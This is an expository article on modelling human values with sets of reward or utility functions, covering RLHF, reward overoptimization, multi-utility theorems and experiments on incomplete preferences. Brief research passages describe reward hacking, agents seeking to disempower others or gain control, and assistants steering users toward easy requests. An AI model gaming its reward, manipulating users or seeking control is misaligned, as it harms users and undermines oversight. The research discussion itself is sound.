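# Representing human values as sets of reward functions rather than a single one

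## One reward function or a set of them

A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number. Developers use reward functions to state a goal for an AI system, which they train, or program to plan, so that the number is as high as possible. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that earns 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The thermostat switches the heater at random at first, but over many trials it settles on heating when the room is cold. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. The optimizer is the procedure that adjusts the policy to increase reward.

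It is much harder to represent what people want with one number per outcome for an assistant that answers questions or helps somebody choose a job than for a thermostat, whose reward function covers everything anyone cares about. Researchers in economics, philosophy and machine learning have therefore proposed using several reward functions at once and treating the differences between them as information.

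The utility function, an older relative of the reward function from decision theory, gives each outcome a number such that a person prefers whichever option has the higher expected number, which is the average over possible outcomes weighted by probability. If a job is equally likely to have a utility of 80 or 20, its expected utility is 50, and the person is indifferent between that job and a certain 50. A utility function describes preferences that somebody has, whereas a reward function is a target that a developer sets. A utility function can also rank whole histories. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a reward usually adds up over single steps, so it cannot express the wish to keep a promise unless the description of each step includes the promise.

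John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a utility function exists for anyone whose preferences obey a short list of axioms. One of these, completeness, requires that for any two options, the person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. This rules out incomparability, where a person has no preference between two options and still has none after one is slightly improved. For example, someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds ten euros a month, but someone who cannot compare them will usually remain undecided after the raise.

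Many specialists deny that rationality requires completeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists incommensurable goods among four major challenges to expected utility theory. According to the same encyclopedia's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality constrains the judgments people make but does not require them to make any. Most decision theorists still make the weaker demand that a person could fill the gaps in their preferences without breaking the other axioms, such as transitivity (whoever prefers X to Y and Y to Z prefers X to Z).

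### Learning a reward from comparisons

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers of language models learn one from people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a neural network that scores single answers, so that its scores predict the picks. The usual link between scores and picks is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as follows, with x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for the answers and r for the score:

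P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts an even split. If the scores differ by 1, it predicts that people pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all comparisons, which pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's.

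The formula uses only the difference between the two answers' rewards. Two reward functions that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt therefore predict the same picks, and Rafailov and colleagues show that they also lead to the same optimal policy. So comparisons never single out one reward function, although this particular ambiguity does no harm. It is more of a problem that every answer gets a number, because this forces the learned ranking to be complete. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that labelers have to pick an answer even when they find the two incomparable.

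With the reward model in hand, developers train the language model to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected score of the answers that the policy π produces. The second is a penalty for straying from the reference policy π_ref, normally the language model as it was before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution over answers has moved from the old one, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model near the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each answer by exp(r(x, y)/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A smaller β gives the score more influence relative to the reference policy.

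### When the score and the value part ways

Overoptimization means pushing a learned reward so hard that its score rises while the true value falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a toy example with three possible outputs, whose true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward mixes acceptability with a spurious feature that the worst output happens to have in abundance, and the resulting rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Suppose that a model starts out producing the three outputs 50%, 49% and 1% of the time. The formula for the best policy then gives these averages:

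| Penalty β | Average reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 0.005 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 0.002 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Mild optimization helps because it moves probability from the mediocre output to the good one, and the reward function ranks those two correctly. Strong optimization shifts probability to the rare output that the reward function scores too highly. At β = 0.005, that output already makes up more than half of what the model produces.

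Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in real language models. Human labels are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead of people to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxy models on these labels. As they optimized against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. When they drew n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Proxies trained on more comparisons reached higher gold scores and showed less of this decline. In their reinforcement learning runs, the KL penalty acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given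 KL divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

In a small experiment with a starker result, Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward based on counts of citations, legal jargon and words. The reward climbed throughout training, but accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% (chance level) to 7%, almost entirely because the share of responses with a properly stated yes or no fell from 90% to 11%. The reward was handwritten, and a cap on response length caused some of the collapse, since long responses hit the cap before reaching the answer line. Sahoo and Shenk cannot yet say how much of the collapse happened because the model learned not to commit to an answer.

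A reward that is too high by the same constant everywhere still ranks every output correctly, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, so selecting harder on it does no harm. The harmful errors are those on the outputs that optimization favors. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows overoptimization, but with smaller gains each round. Lambert calls overoptimization unavoidable in RLHF because the reward is itself a learned model.

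In the toy example, the overrated output has a reward of 0.64 and the good one 0.62, and you can't tell from the two numbers that one of them is a guess. This is one reason to want more than one reward function.

### Keeping more than one function

The proposal is to keep every reward function that could plausibly represent the person's values, and to consider all of them when making a choice. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, arrived at it through a problem in ethics. Philosophers have proved that no complete ranking of possible populations can satisfy certain short lists of widely shared principles, because together the principles produce a cycle in which each population has to be better than the next. Eckersley argues that learning the ranking from human feedback does not avoid this problem if the result is still a complete ranking. Eckersley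 suggests using either a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked, or a probability distribution over complete orders. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add other candidates, including rewards with several components and utilities that are intervals.

For example, an assistant might choose among five options for a person who values both career and family. The utility function u1 puts most of the weight on career, and u2 puts most of it on family. Each score is an expected utility, so it already accounts for uncertainty about how a job will turn out.

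| Option | u1 (career-weighted) | u2 (family-weighted) |
|---|---|---|
| A: a post abroad | 100 | 10 |
| B: part-time work at home | 10 | 90 |
| C: a hybrid job | 50 | 40 |
| D: a worse hybrid job | 45 | 30 |
| N: doing nothing | 42 | 42 |

C scores higher than D under both reward functions. Ranking the options any further requires a rule for choosing when the functions disagree, and the right rule depends partly on why there are two functions.

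A set of reward functions may represent what the assistant doesn't yet know, such as the one definite way a person weighs career against family. Most formal work on AI assistance starts from this kind of uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues describe the standard setting as one in which only the human knows the utility function and the machine must learn it. The set then shrinks as evidence comes in. For instance, in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) keep the whole region of reward weights that fits a person's answers so far and narrow it to any desired tolerance, with a provable limit on how many questions that takes.

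A set can also be needed when the assistant knows the person perfectly well, because the person may have no ranking of some options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and yet not find them equally good, and experiments suggest that people do have such gaps in their preferences. The set then contains the different ways the person could consistently fill the gaps, an idea that a representation theorem makes exact. More questions would locate the gaps more precisely without closing them. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people construct their preferences from reasons and values as they go, so being asked might lead the person to settle the matter. The set would get smaller, but the question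 would have changed the person's preferences, so it would be wrong to say the assistant had discovered them.

The columns might also belong to different people. For example, u1 could be one spouse's view of the move and u2 the other's. For a chatbot, the columns could represent thousands of labelers who disagree about what a good answer is. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes current methods for tuning language models for treating preferences as homogeneous and static. More data from the same people would measure their disagreement more precisely, but it couldn't settle whether the assistant should average their preferences, take turns or look for a compromise, because that is a question about fairness.

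These situations can look identical in the data. Suppose that 60% of the recorded picks favor one answer over another. The Bradley–Terry model fits a score gap of about 0.41, since σ(0.41) ≈ 0.6. That split could come from one person who has a slight preference and chooses inconsistently, a torn person who had to pick something each time, or a hundred people of whom sixty firmly prefer the first answer. Eckersley noticed a version of this problem in systems that let people decline to choose. These systems treat "I don't know" as no information and "I don't mind" as a near tie, then build a complete ranking either way, so they cannot record that someone is torn.

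The assistant should respond differently in each case. If it doesn't know the person's ranking, another question is worth the person's time, and it can truthfully report that it does not yet know what the person prefers. If the person has no ranking, that report is false, and the assistant could ask many more questions without getting closer to an answer. If two people differ, each may have a definite preference, and an assistant that reported "uncertainty about what you want" would be wrong about both.

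## Incomplete preferences as agreement among utility functions

Completeness is the only axiom of expected utility theory that requires a person to rank different options. The others apply only if the person already has certain preferences. Transitivity, for example, requires someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z to prefer X to Z, but this requirement does not arise if the person does not rank X against Y. A theory can therefore drop completeness and keep the other axioms.

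The mathematician Robert Aumann was the first to drop the completeness axiom systematically. His *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) built a parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory for people who leave some options unranked. Aumann thought that none of the axioms described people accurately, but he found only completeness hard to accept as an ideal of rationality too. Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves called it "very dubious" whether the axiom was an appropriate idealization, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recall in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*.

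### From one utility function to a set

Aumann looked for a single utility function that respects whatever preferences a person does have. If the person prefers lottery p to lottery q (a lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes), p must have the higher expected utility. If the person is indifferent, p and q must have equal expected utility, but neither implication has to hold in reverse.

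Suppose that someone choosing among jobs A, B, C and D from the earlier example prefers one to another exactly when it does better under both u1 and u2. Their only preference is then for C over D. The average of u1 and u2 respects this preference, with 45 for C and 37.5 for D. But it also puts A (55) above B (50), where the person has no preference, and the averages alone don't show that this difference is spurious. Evren (2012) explains in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* that maximizing a function of Aumann's kind always leads to an option to which the person prefers no other, but the function doesn't show where the person is undecided.

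To recover the gaps as well, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, used a set of utility functions. Their theorem, which Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, restate, concerns a compact metric space X of outcomes. Compact means that every sequence of outcomes has a subsequence that converges to an outcome in X, which is true of any finite set. Write p ≽ q if the person finds p at least as good as q. The axioms are:

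- **Reflexivity:** p ≽ p.
- **Transitivity:** if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- **Independence:** for any lottery r and any α above 0 and up to 1, p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r.
- **Continuity:** if pₙ ≽ qₙ for every n, and the two sequences converge to p and q, then p ≽ q.

The relation ≽ satisfies all four if and only if there is a compact set U of continuous utility functions such that

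p ≽ q exactly when E_p[u] − E_q[u] ≥ 0 for every u in U

where E_p[u] is the expected value of u under p. This is a multi-utility representation. The person strictly prefers p when it does at least as well under every member of U and better under at least one. Indifference means a tie under every member. If p does better under one member and q under another, the person cannot compare them.

The formula also applies to lotteries. A fair coin flip between A and B has expected scores of 55 and 50, while C scores 50 and 40. The person therefore prefers the coin flip to C, even though they have no preference between C and A or between C and B.

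Different sets can represent the same preferences. McCarthy and colleagues prove a general version of Dubra and colleagues' uniqueness result. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when they become identical after each is enlarged with all constant functions, then all sums of members with non-negative weights, and then all limits of such sums. Multiplying u2 by ten, or adding the average of u1 and u2 as a third member, therefore changes no preferences. But multiplying u2 by ten does change the average scores, from 55 for A and 50 for B to 100 for A and 455 for B, so B now leads. Similarly, adding mixtures weighted toward u1 or toward u2 can change the result of a majority vote among the members. Averaging or counting the members of U thus requires information that the preferences do not contain.

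Maximizing only one function from the set has a different flaw. If a job scores 45 under u1 and 40 under u2, the person strictly prefers C, which scores 50 and 40. But u2 ties the two, so a system that maximized u2 alone might choose the worse job. Evren shows that the theorem typically yields some functions like u2, which tie options that the person strictly ranks. The set may also have to be infinite, even when there are only finitely many outcomes.

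### Why the theorem holds

With n outcomes, a lottery is a list of n probabilities, and the difference p − q is a direction in which some outcomes gain probability and others lose it. Independence implies that whether p ≽ q depends only on this direction. Suppose that p − q = p′ − q′. Then ½p + ½q′ and ½p′ + ½q are the same lottery. By independence, p ≽ q exactly when ½p + ½q′ ≽ ½q + ½q′, and p′ ≽ q′ exactly when ½p′ + ½q ≽ ½q′ + ½q. These are the same comparison, so p ≽ q exactly when p′ ≽ q′. For example, if moving ten percentage points of probability from D to C is an improvement from one starting point, it is an improvement from all of them. The size of the difference doesn't matter either, because mixing both lotteries with a third shrinks the difference but keeps its direction and, by independence, the preference.

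Let K be the set of all directions that lead to something at least as good. By transitivity, two such steps in a row also lead to something at least as good, so K contains the sum of any two of its members. K is a convex cone, a wedge with its tip at zero. Continuity makes it closed, meaning that it includes its boundary.

Take any direction d outside K. By the separating hyperplane theorem, there is a flat surface through zero with K on one side and d strictly on the other. This surface corresponds to a list of n numbers, one for each outcome, which is a utility function u. The sum of (pᵢ − qᵢ)uᵢ over the outcomes is the difference in expected utility between p and q. It is never negative for directions in K, but it is negative for d. So whenever p ≽ q fails, some utility function gives p a lower expected utility than q. U is the set of all utility functions that are never negative on K,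 called the dual cone of K. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014) state the result in this form in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* and note that K is unique.

If preferences are complete, K contains at least one of every direction and its reverse, so the cone is half of the space and one utility function is enough. If a person is indifferent between two lotteries, K contains both the direction from one to the other and its reverse, but it contains neither if the person cannot compare them. For example, moving ten percentage points of probability from B to C raises expected u1 by 4 and lowers expected u2 by 5, so neither that move nor its reverse is in K.

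### Infinitely many outcomes

For finitely many outcomes, a weaker form of continuity is enough: if every mixture of p with some r is better than q, however small the share of r, then p is at least as good as q. Dubra and colleagues asked whether this axiom is enough in general, and McCarthy and colleagues proved that it is not. Whenever a compact space has infinitely many outcomes, such as every salary from zero to 100,000 euros, some preferences satisfy the weaker axiom, transitivity and independence, but no set of utility functions represents them. McCarthy and colleagues left open whether a condition of intermediate strength, in which one of the two lotteries stays fixed while the other converges, would be enough.

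They also found that the weaker axiom is enough under an extra assumption. There must be a countable list of value differences such that every other difference is at most a finite multiple of one on the list. Aumann had run into a related problem decades earlier, and his 1964 correction withdrew one of his original theorems as stated. It restored the theorem for preferences defined by finitely many linear functions, or under stronger continuity assumptions.

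These complications matter more for economics than for language models. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a length limit can produce only finitely many answers, so the simple version of the theorem covers lotteries over them.

### The small-improvement test

Someone with no preference between B and D may be indifferent or may be unable to compare them. As with the ten-euro raise in the earlier example, slightly improving one option shows which. C is a slight improvement on D, so if B and D were equally good, C would be better than B. But C scores higher than B under u1 (50 to 10) and lower under u2 (40 to 90), so the person still has no preference and was therefore not indifferent between B and D. The same holds for larger improvements to D, as long as the family-weighted score (u2) stays below B's 90.

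An assistant might still record both shrugs as indifference. It would then rank B level with both C and D, but C above D, which breaks transitivity. Hara and colleagues describe this kind of preference by replacing "every u in U" in the formula with "some u in U", so that p counts as at least as good as q when at least one member favors it. The relation becomes complete, but indifference is no longer transitive. Separately, a shrug can persist because the improvement was too small to notice.

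According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the statistician Leonard Savage hinted at the argument in 1954, before it had its name, and R. Duncan Luce presented a version in 1958, crediting it to Howard Raiffa. They wrote about preferences, whereas the legal philosopher Joseph Raz applied the test in 1986 to whether one option really is better than another. Raz's example is a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career doesn't seem better than the musical one either. Raz concluded that such options cannot be compared at all. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, trace the contemporary debate to this test, which Raz called the mark of incommensurability.

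### Parity, vagueness and ignorance

In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang accepts the test but rejects Raz's conclusion. She argues that there is a fourth way for two things to compare, besides "better than", "worse than" and "equally good", which is being "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with somebody clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo, must be comparable with Mozart. Since neither artist is more creative and they are not equally creative, they must be related in some other way.

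Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument has the same structure as the ancient paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing all of them does. "Comparable" may be vague in the way that "heap" is. The objection seems serious, because the argument needs the small-difference principle at every step of a long chain. The dispute affects whether a choice between the two options can rest on a comparison, but it doesn't affect the set of utility functions, where parity and incomparability would both appear as disagreement between members.

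The philosopher John Broome thinks vagueness explains the gaps entirely. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help. In the same way, it may be indeterminate whether the law career is better than the musical one. Raz thinks it is false that either career is better, whereas Broome thinks it is neither true nor false.

Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. The argument uses a "collapsing principle": if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. As the law career is improved step by step, it eventually becomes clearly better than the musical one. If there is a zone along the way in which neither is better, one would expect it to have a blurry edge, where it is false that music is better and indeterminate whether law is. But the principle implies that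 law is better there, so the edge must be sharp. Broome finds this unbelievable and concludes that there is no such zone. Several philosophers have produced counterexamples to the principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry judges that they weaken the argument. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also disputes it, and offers a formal model with room for both phenomena. Even if the counterexamples succeed, the small-improvement test alone cannot rule out that one of the three ordinary relations holds between the careers and it is indeterminate which.

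Others attribute the gaps to ignorance. They think one career is better, but people don't know enough to see which. Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl use evidence from language to argue that if two things can be compared for some quality, one must have at least as much of it as the other. Even if they are right about "better", a person can still lack a preference, and the theorem is about preferences.

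All of these views can use a set of utility functions, but the set means something different in each. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz analyzes "better" as "what one is rationally required to prefer" and parity as permission to prefer either option, so the set contains the permissible ways to value things. On Broome's view, it could contain the admissible ways to make "better" precise, and on the ignorance view, the hypotheses about which careers are better. Only the ignorance view would justify an assistant in telling the person that there is still an answer to find.

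### Adding up people who have gaps

John Harsanyi considered individuals and a society that all have complete expected-utility preferences. He proved in 1955 that if society finds p at least as good as q whenever every individual does (the Pareto condition), then society's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones, with no negative weights. Many people consider this a strong argument for utilitarianism. Danan and colleagues extended the theorem to people with incomplete preferences when there are finitely many outcomes.

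Under the Pareto condition, society also has a set of utility functions. Each is a weighted sum of one utility function from every individual's set, with non-negative weights, plus a constant that makes no difference. The result needs a technical condition, which holds if finitely many functions can represent each person's preferences. Without it, some social functions may only be limits of such sums. If society only has to be indifferent when every individual is, each person can contribute two functions, one with a positive weight and one with a negative weight.

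For example, let the person who is torn between u1 and u2 have a partner with complete preferences, who gives A 20, B 60, C 50 and D 40. With equal weights, the household has two candidate functions:

| Option | u1 + partner | u2 + partner |
|---|---|---|
| A: a post abroad | 120 | 30 |
| B: part-time work at home | 70 | 150 |
| C: a hybrid job | 100 | 90 |
| D: a worse hybrid job | 85 | 70 |

A household that keeps both functions prefers C to D but doesn't rank A against B. Keeping only one function would make its preferences complete. With only the first, it would prefer A to B, even though the partner prefers B and the other person doesn't rank them. The Pareto condition allows this because it applies only when everyone ranks the two options. So the theorem limits the form of the household's preferences but lets it rank options that one member leaves unranked, even against the other's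 preference. Society can also have less complete preferences than its members, and in the extreme case it ranks only the options that everyone ranks the same way.

The weights can depend on the choice of utility functions. In one example from Danan and colleagues, society's set includes a function that gives the second person a weight of ¼ and another that gives that person a weight of ¾. Each weight is paired with a different one of that person's utility functions, and the set excludes the swapped pairings. So it isn't always possible to decide how much each person counts before deciding which utility function represents their values. A developer who combines thousands of labelers' preferences into a single reward function makes both decisions at once.

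### Population ethics and the case for partial orders

Eckersley arrives at incomplete orderings from ethical principles that conflict. The simplest of the impossibility theorems in that paper, from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, goes roughly as follows:

1. Start with a population H of very happy people. Make them happier still and add many people whose lives are barely worth living. The result is no worse than H.
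2. Level everyone to the same very low but positive welfare. If the added group is large enough, the equal population is at least as good as the unequal one.
3. Make everybody in the equal population slightly better off, still at a very low level. This is better.
4. Yet for a suitable H, H is at least as good as any population at a very low level of welfare.

In a complete ranking, the first three steps put the final population above H, but the fourth puts H at least as high as the final population. Eckersley thinks this matters in practice for systems that allocate doctors' time or medical budgets, because these allocations affect who lives, for how long and how well.

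A partial order can leave some of the four comparisons unranked, so that it never contradicts the principles behind them. Eckersley proves that at least two must be unranked, because if three hold, transitivity links them into a chain that ranks the fourth the wrong way. The ordering then no longer fully satisfies the principles behind the unranked comparisons.

A probability distribution over complete orders has a similar limit. Each complete order violates at least one of the n principles in the cycle, so the probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and the largest is at least 1/n. With four principles, at least one has a 25% or greater chance of being violated.

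Some philosophers instead accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, such as that a huge population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley considers it irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree so much. This is an argument from caution, so someone confident about which principle to reject has little reason to accept it.

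Eckersley acknowledges that partial orders leave a system without instructions when options are unranked. The system could, for example, do nothing, ask a human, choose at random or search for a clearly better option, but Eckersley calls none of these ideal. A probability distribution allows finer rules, such as taking the option most likely to be best if it leads by some margin and asking for supervision otherwise.

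The paper ends by conjecturing that powerful agents certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless the others threaten a wide range of objectives. Eckersley offers no proof of either conjecture, and the second looks doubtful for an agent that acts on unanimity. If gaining control would help under every utility function in the set, such an agent would seek it, however much the functions differ on other matters.

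### Beyond a single utility function

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to using a single utility function to summarize even one person's values. Doing so means assuming that the person can always trade career against family at some rate, and the function doesn't explain why that rate is right. They also worry that if a system with complete preferences ranks one career above another when the person has no view, it may steer the person toward that career.

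They want any replacement to be compact, because a bare list of comparisons takes a lot of space and gives little guidance in new situations. They suggest rewards with several components, interval utilities, and conditional preference networks. A conditional preference network stores preferences about one feature given others ("if the job is abroad, I'd rather have a short contract") and leaves many combinations unranked. Interval utilities can lose information that a set of functions keeps. Evren points out that one interval model, by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, excludes the pattern in the coin-flip example, where someone prefers an even chance of A or B to C but cannot rank any two of A, B, and C.

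Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose that systems model human choice in three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by each relevant value, such as income or time with children. The person then weighs the values against one another as far as they are willing to in that context, which may leave some options unranked against each other. Finally, the person decides using the resulting partial ranking. A set of utility functions represents this ranking but not the reasons behind it, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a system needs in order to predict what the person would endorse in an unfamiliar situation.

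They suggest that the AI system's own preferences be complete only within a context. An assistant that adds up reward across all its tasks has an incentive to talk users into requests that are easy to satisfy. That incentive should disappear if the assistant ranks all outcomes within any fixed schedule of tasks but has no preference between outcomes under different schedules. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale.

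More broadly, they recommend that an AI system follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, instead of treating preferences as the target. The people it affects would negotiate and agree on these standards. The standards could forbid an assistant from exploiting a person's indecision, but they would still have to specify what it should do when the person has no preference and something has to be chosen.

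## Indifference regions and what forced comparisons hide

A person may have no preference between two options because the difference is too small to notice or care about, even if a single utility function describes everything they want. Luce's 1956 example was someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Imagine 401 cups, each with a hundredth of a cube more sugar than the one before. The person can't taste the difference between any cup and the next, so they are indifferent between the two, but they still prefer the first cup to the last.

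In a threshold model, a person prefers x to y exactly when

u(x) > u(y) + δ

where δ is the smallest difference that the person notices or cares about. Options within δ of each other lie in an indifference region. On the career-weighted scale u1 from the earlier example, C scores 50, D scores 45 and N (doing nothing) scores 42. With δ = 6, the person is indifferent between C and D and between D and N, but prefers C to N. So indifference is not transitive, although strict preference still is.

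### Semiorders and interval orders

Luce called this kind of preference a semiorder. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that, for finitely many options, a utility function with a fixed threshold exists exactly when strict preference meets these conditions:

- Nobody prefers an option to itself.
- If someone prefers a to b and c to d, they also prefer a to d or c to b.
- If someone prefers a to b and b to c, then for any option d they prefer a to d or d to c.

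The last condition holds in a threshold model because a must be more than 2δ above c, so no option can be within δ of both.

This condition is too strict if some options are harder to judge than others. Someone might value three jobs in a familiar field at 39–41, 54–56 and 69–71, but a job in an unfamiliar field at anywhere from 30 to 80. They can rank the familiar jobs but cannot place the unfamiliar one above or below any of them. In 1970, Peter Fishburn dropped the last condition and called the result an interval order. Each option x has a utility interval from l(x) to h(x), and a person prefers x to y exactly when l(x) > h(y), meaning that all of x's interval lies above y's. A semiorder is the special case in which all the intervals can have the same width.

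*On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) extends utility intervals to lotteries. Its theory generalizes expected utility but needs several "sure-thing" axioms to guarantee that intervals can represent the preferences. Intervals exclude the coin-flip pattern that Evren described, and the reason is easy to see if the ends of a lottery's interval are probability-weighted averages. When the person prefers neither A nor B to C, l(A) and l(B) are both at most h(C). Their average is too, so the person cannot prefer a coin flip between A and B to C.

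### Telling a threshold from a conflict

A set of utility functions describes someone whose considerations conflict, however well that person can tell the options apart. Replacing the set with an interval for each option can hide agreement between the functions. Across u1 and u2, C's utility ranges from 40 to 50 and D's from 30 to 45. These intervals overlap, so an interval order leaves the two jobs unranked, even though both functions rank C above D.

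The small-improvement test doesn't separate a threshold from a conflict, because a wide interval for B can overlap with both D and the slightly better C. Improving both options does. Let A⁺ and B⁺ be the post abroad and the part-time job with a raise that adds 3 points to every score, and suppose that the person notices the raise in each case. In a threshold model,

[u(A⁺) − u(B)] + [u(B⁺) − u(A)] = [u(A⁺) − u(A)] + [u(B⁺) − u(B)]

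Both differences on the right are greater than δ, so at least one on the left must be too. The person must therefore prefer A⁺ to B or B⁺ to A. The second condition in the list above requires the same of every interval order. But someone torn between u1 and u2 has neither preference, because A⁺ scores 103 and 13 against B's 10 and 90, and B⁺ scores 13 and 93 against A's 100 and 10. An assistant could ask these four questions and, if the answers were reliable, rule out every threshold and interval model.

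### Do people's preferences have gaps?

Ordinary choices cannot show whether people's preferences are complete, because people who have to choose will choose something. As Danan (2005) notes in *Dissertation Abstract*, choices reveal preferences straightforwardly if one assumes that preferences are complete. To test that assumption, experimenters have to give people a way to avoid choosing.

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let people pay a small fee to postpone choosing between a lottery and a sure amount of money. Someone who is merely indifferent has no reason to pay. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) reply that this conclusion assumes a link between incomplete preferences and a liking for flexibility. People might pay to postpone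 for another reason, such as expecting their mood to change.

Cettolin and Riedl gave 55 people a list of 21 choices between two urns, each with 100 red and black balls. People won €15 if they drew a ball of the color they had chosen. They knew the mix in the first urn, which changed by five balls from one choice to the next. The second urn had the same unknown mix throughout. People could also tick "I am indifferent", which left the choice to a fair random device. Someone who acts on a single probability for the unknown urn should tick that option at most once, since the known urn gets steadily better or worse down the list. Of the 35 people left after Cettolin and Riedl excluded those who made plainly inferior choices, 48% ticked it at least twice.

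These gaps seem to come from not knowing the odds. When another group was offered a sure €7.50 in place of the unknown urn, 90% ticked indifference at most once, which would be surprising if people were just failing to notice small differences. So the experiment is better evidence for gaps that come from uncertain beliefs than for gaps in what people value. A taste for randomizing may also explain some of the pattern, and *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) added a task to separate the explanations. Among the people whose choices conflicted with the standard theories, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, and about a third as if they liked to randomize between the urns. The rest fit both descriptions.

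Agranov and Ortoleva (2023), in *Ranges of Randomization*, measured how wide the undecided range is. They analyzed 148 students who compared sure amounts with a lottery that paid $20 or nothing with equal chances. For each sure amount, a student picked a number from 0 to 10 that set the odds of getting that amount or the lottery. Under expected utility, a student has no reason to pick anything but 0 or 10, except at one amount where the options may tie. But 72% of the students chose numbers in between for several amounts, on average from $5.30 to $11.90. More than half did so even when Agranov and Ortoleva counted only the amounts where each option had at least a 40% chance.

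Many students in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment chose to randomize, but hardly anyone in Cettolin and Riedl's repeatedly ticked indifference between a lottery and a sure €7.50. The format probably explains much of the difference. Cettolin and Riedl offered only an even draw, labelled "indifferent", whereas Agranov and Ortoleva let students choose the odds and used no such label. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how many people have incomplete preferences.

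Mixing may not indicate a gap in someone's preferences, because a person with complete preferences that violate expected utility can strictly prefer the mixture to both options. *Difficult Decisions* describes an experiment that compares people's choices with those that very general classes of complete preferences allow. When people's choices didn't fit expected utility with subjective probabilities, they usually didn't fit these broader classes either, which limits how much complete preferences can explain. The choices that suggested incomplete preferences also tended to go with deliberate randomization, so mixing may often be how people handle a gap.

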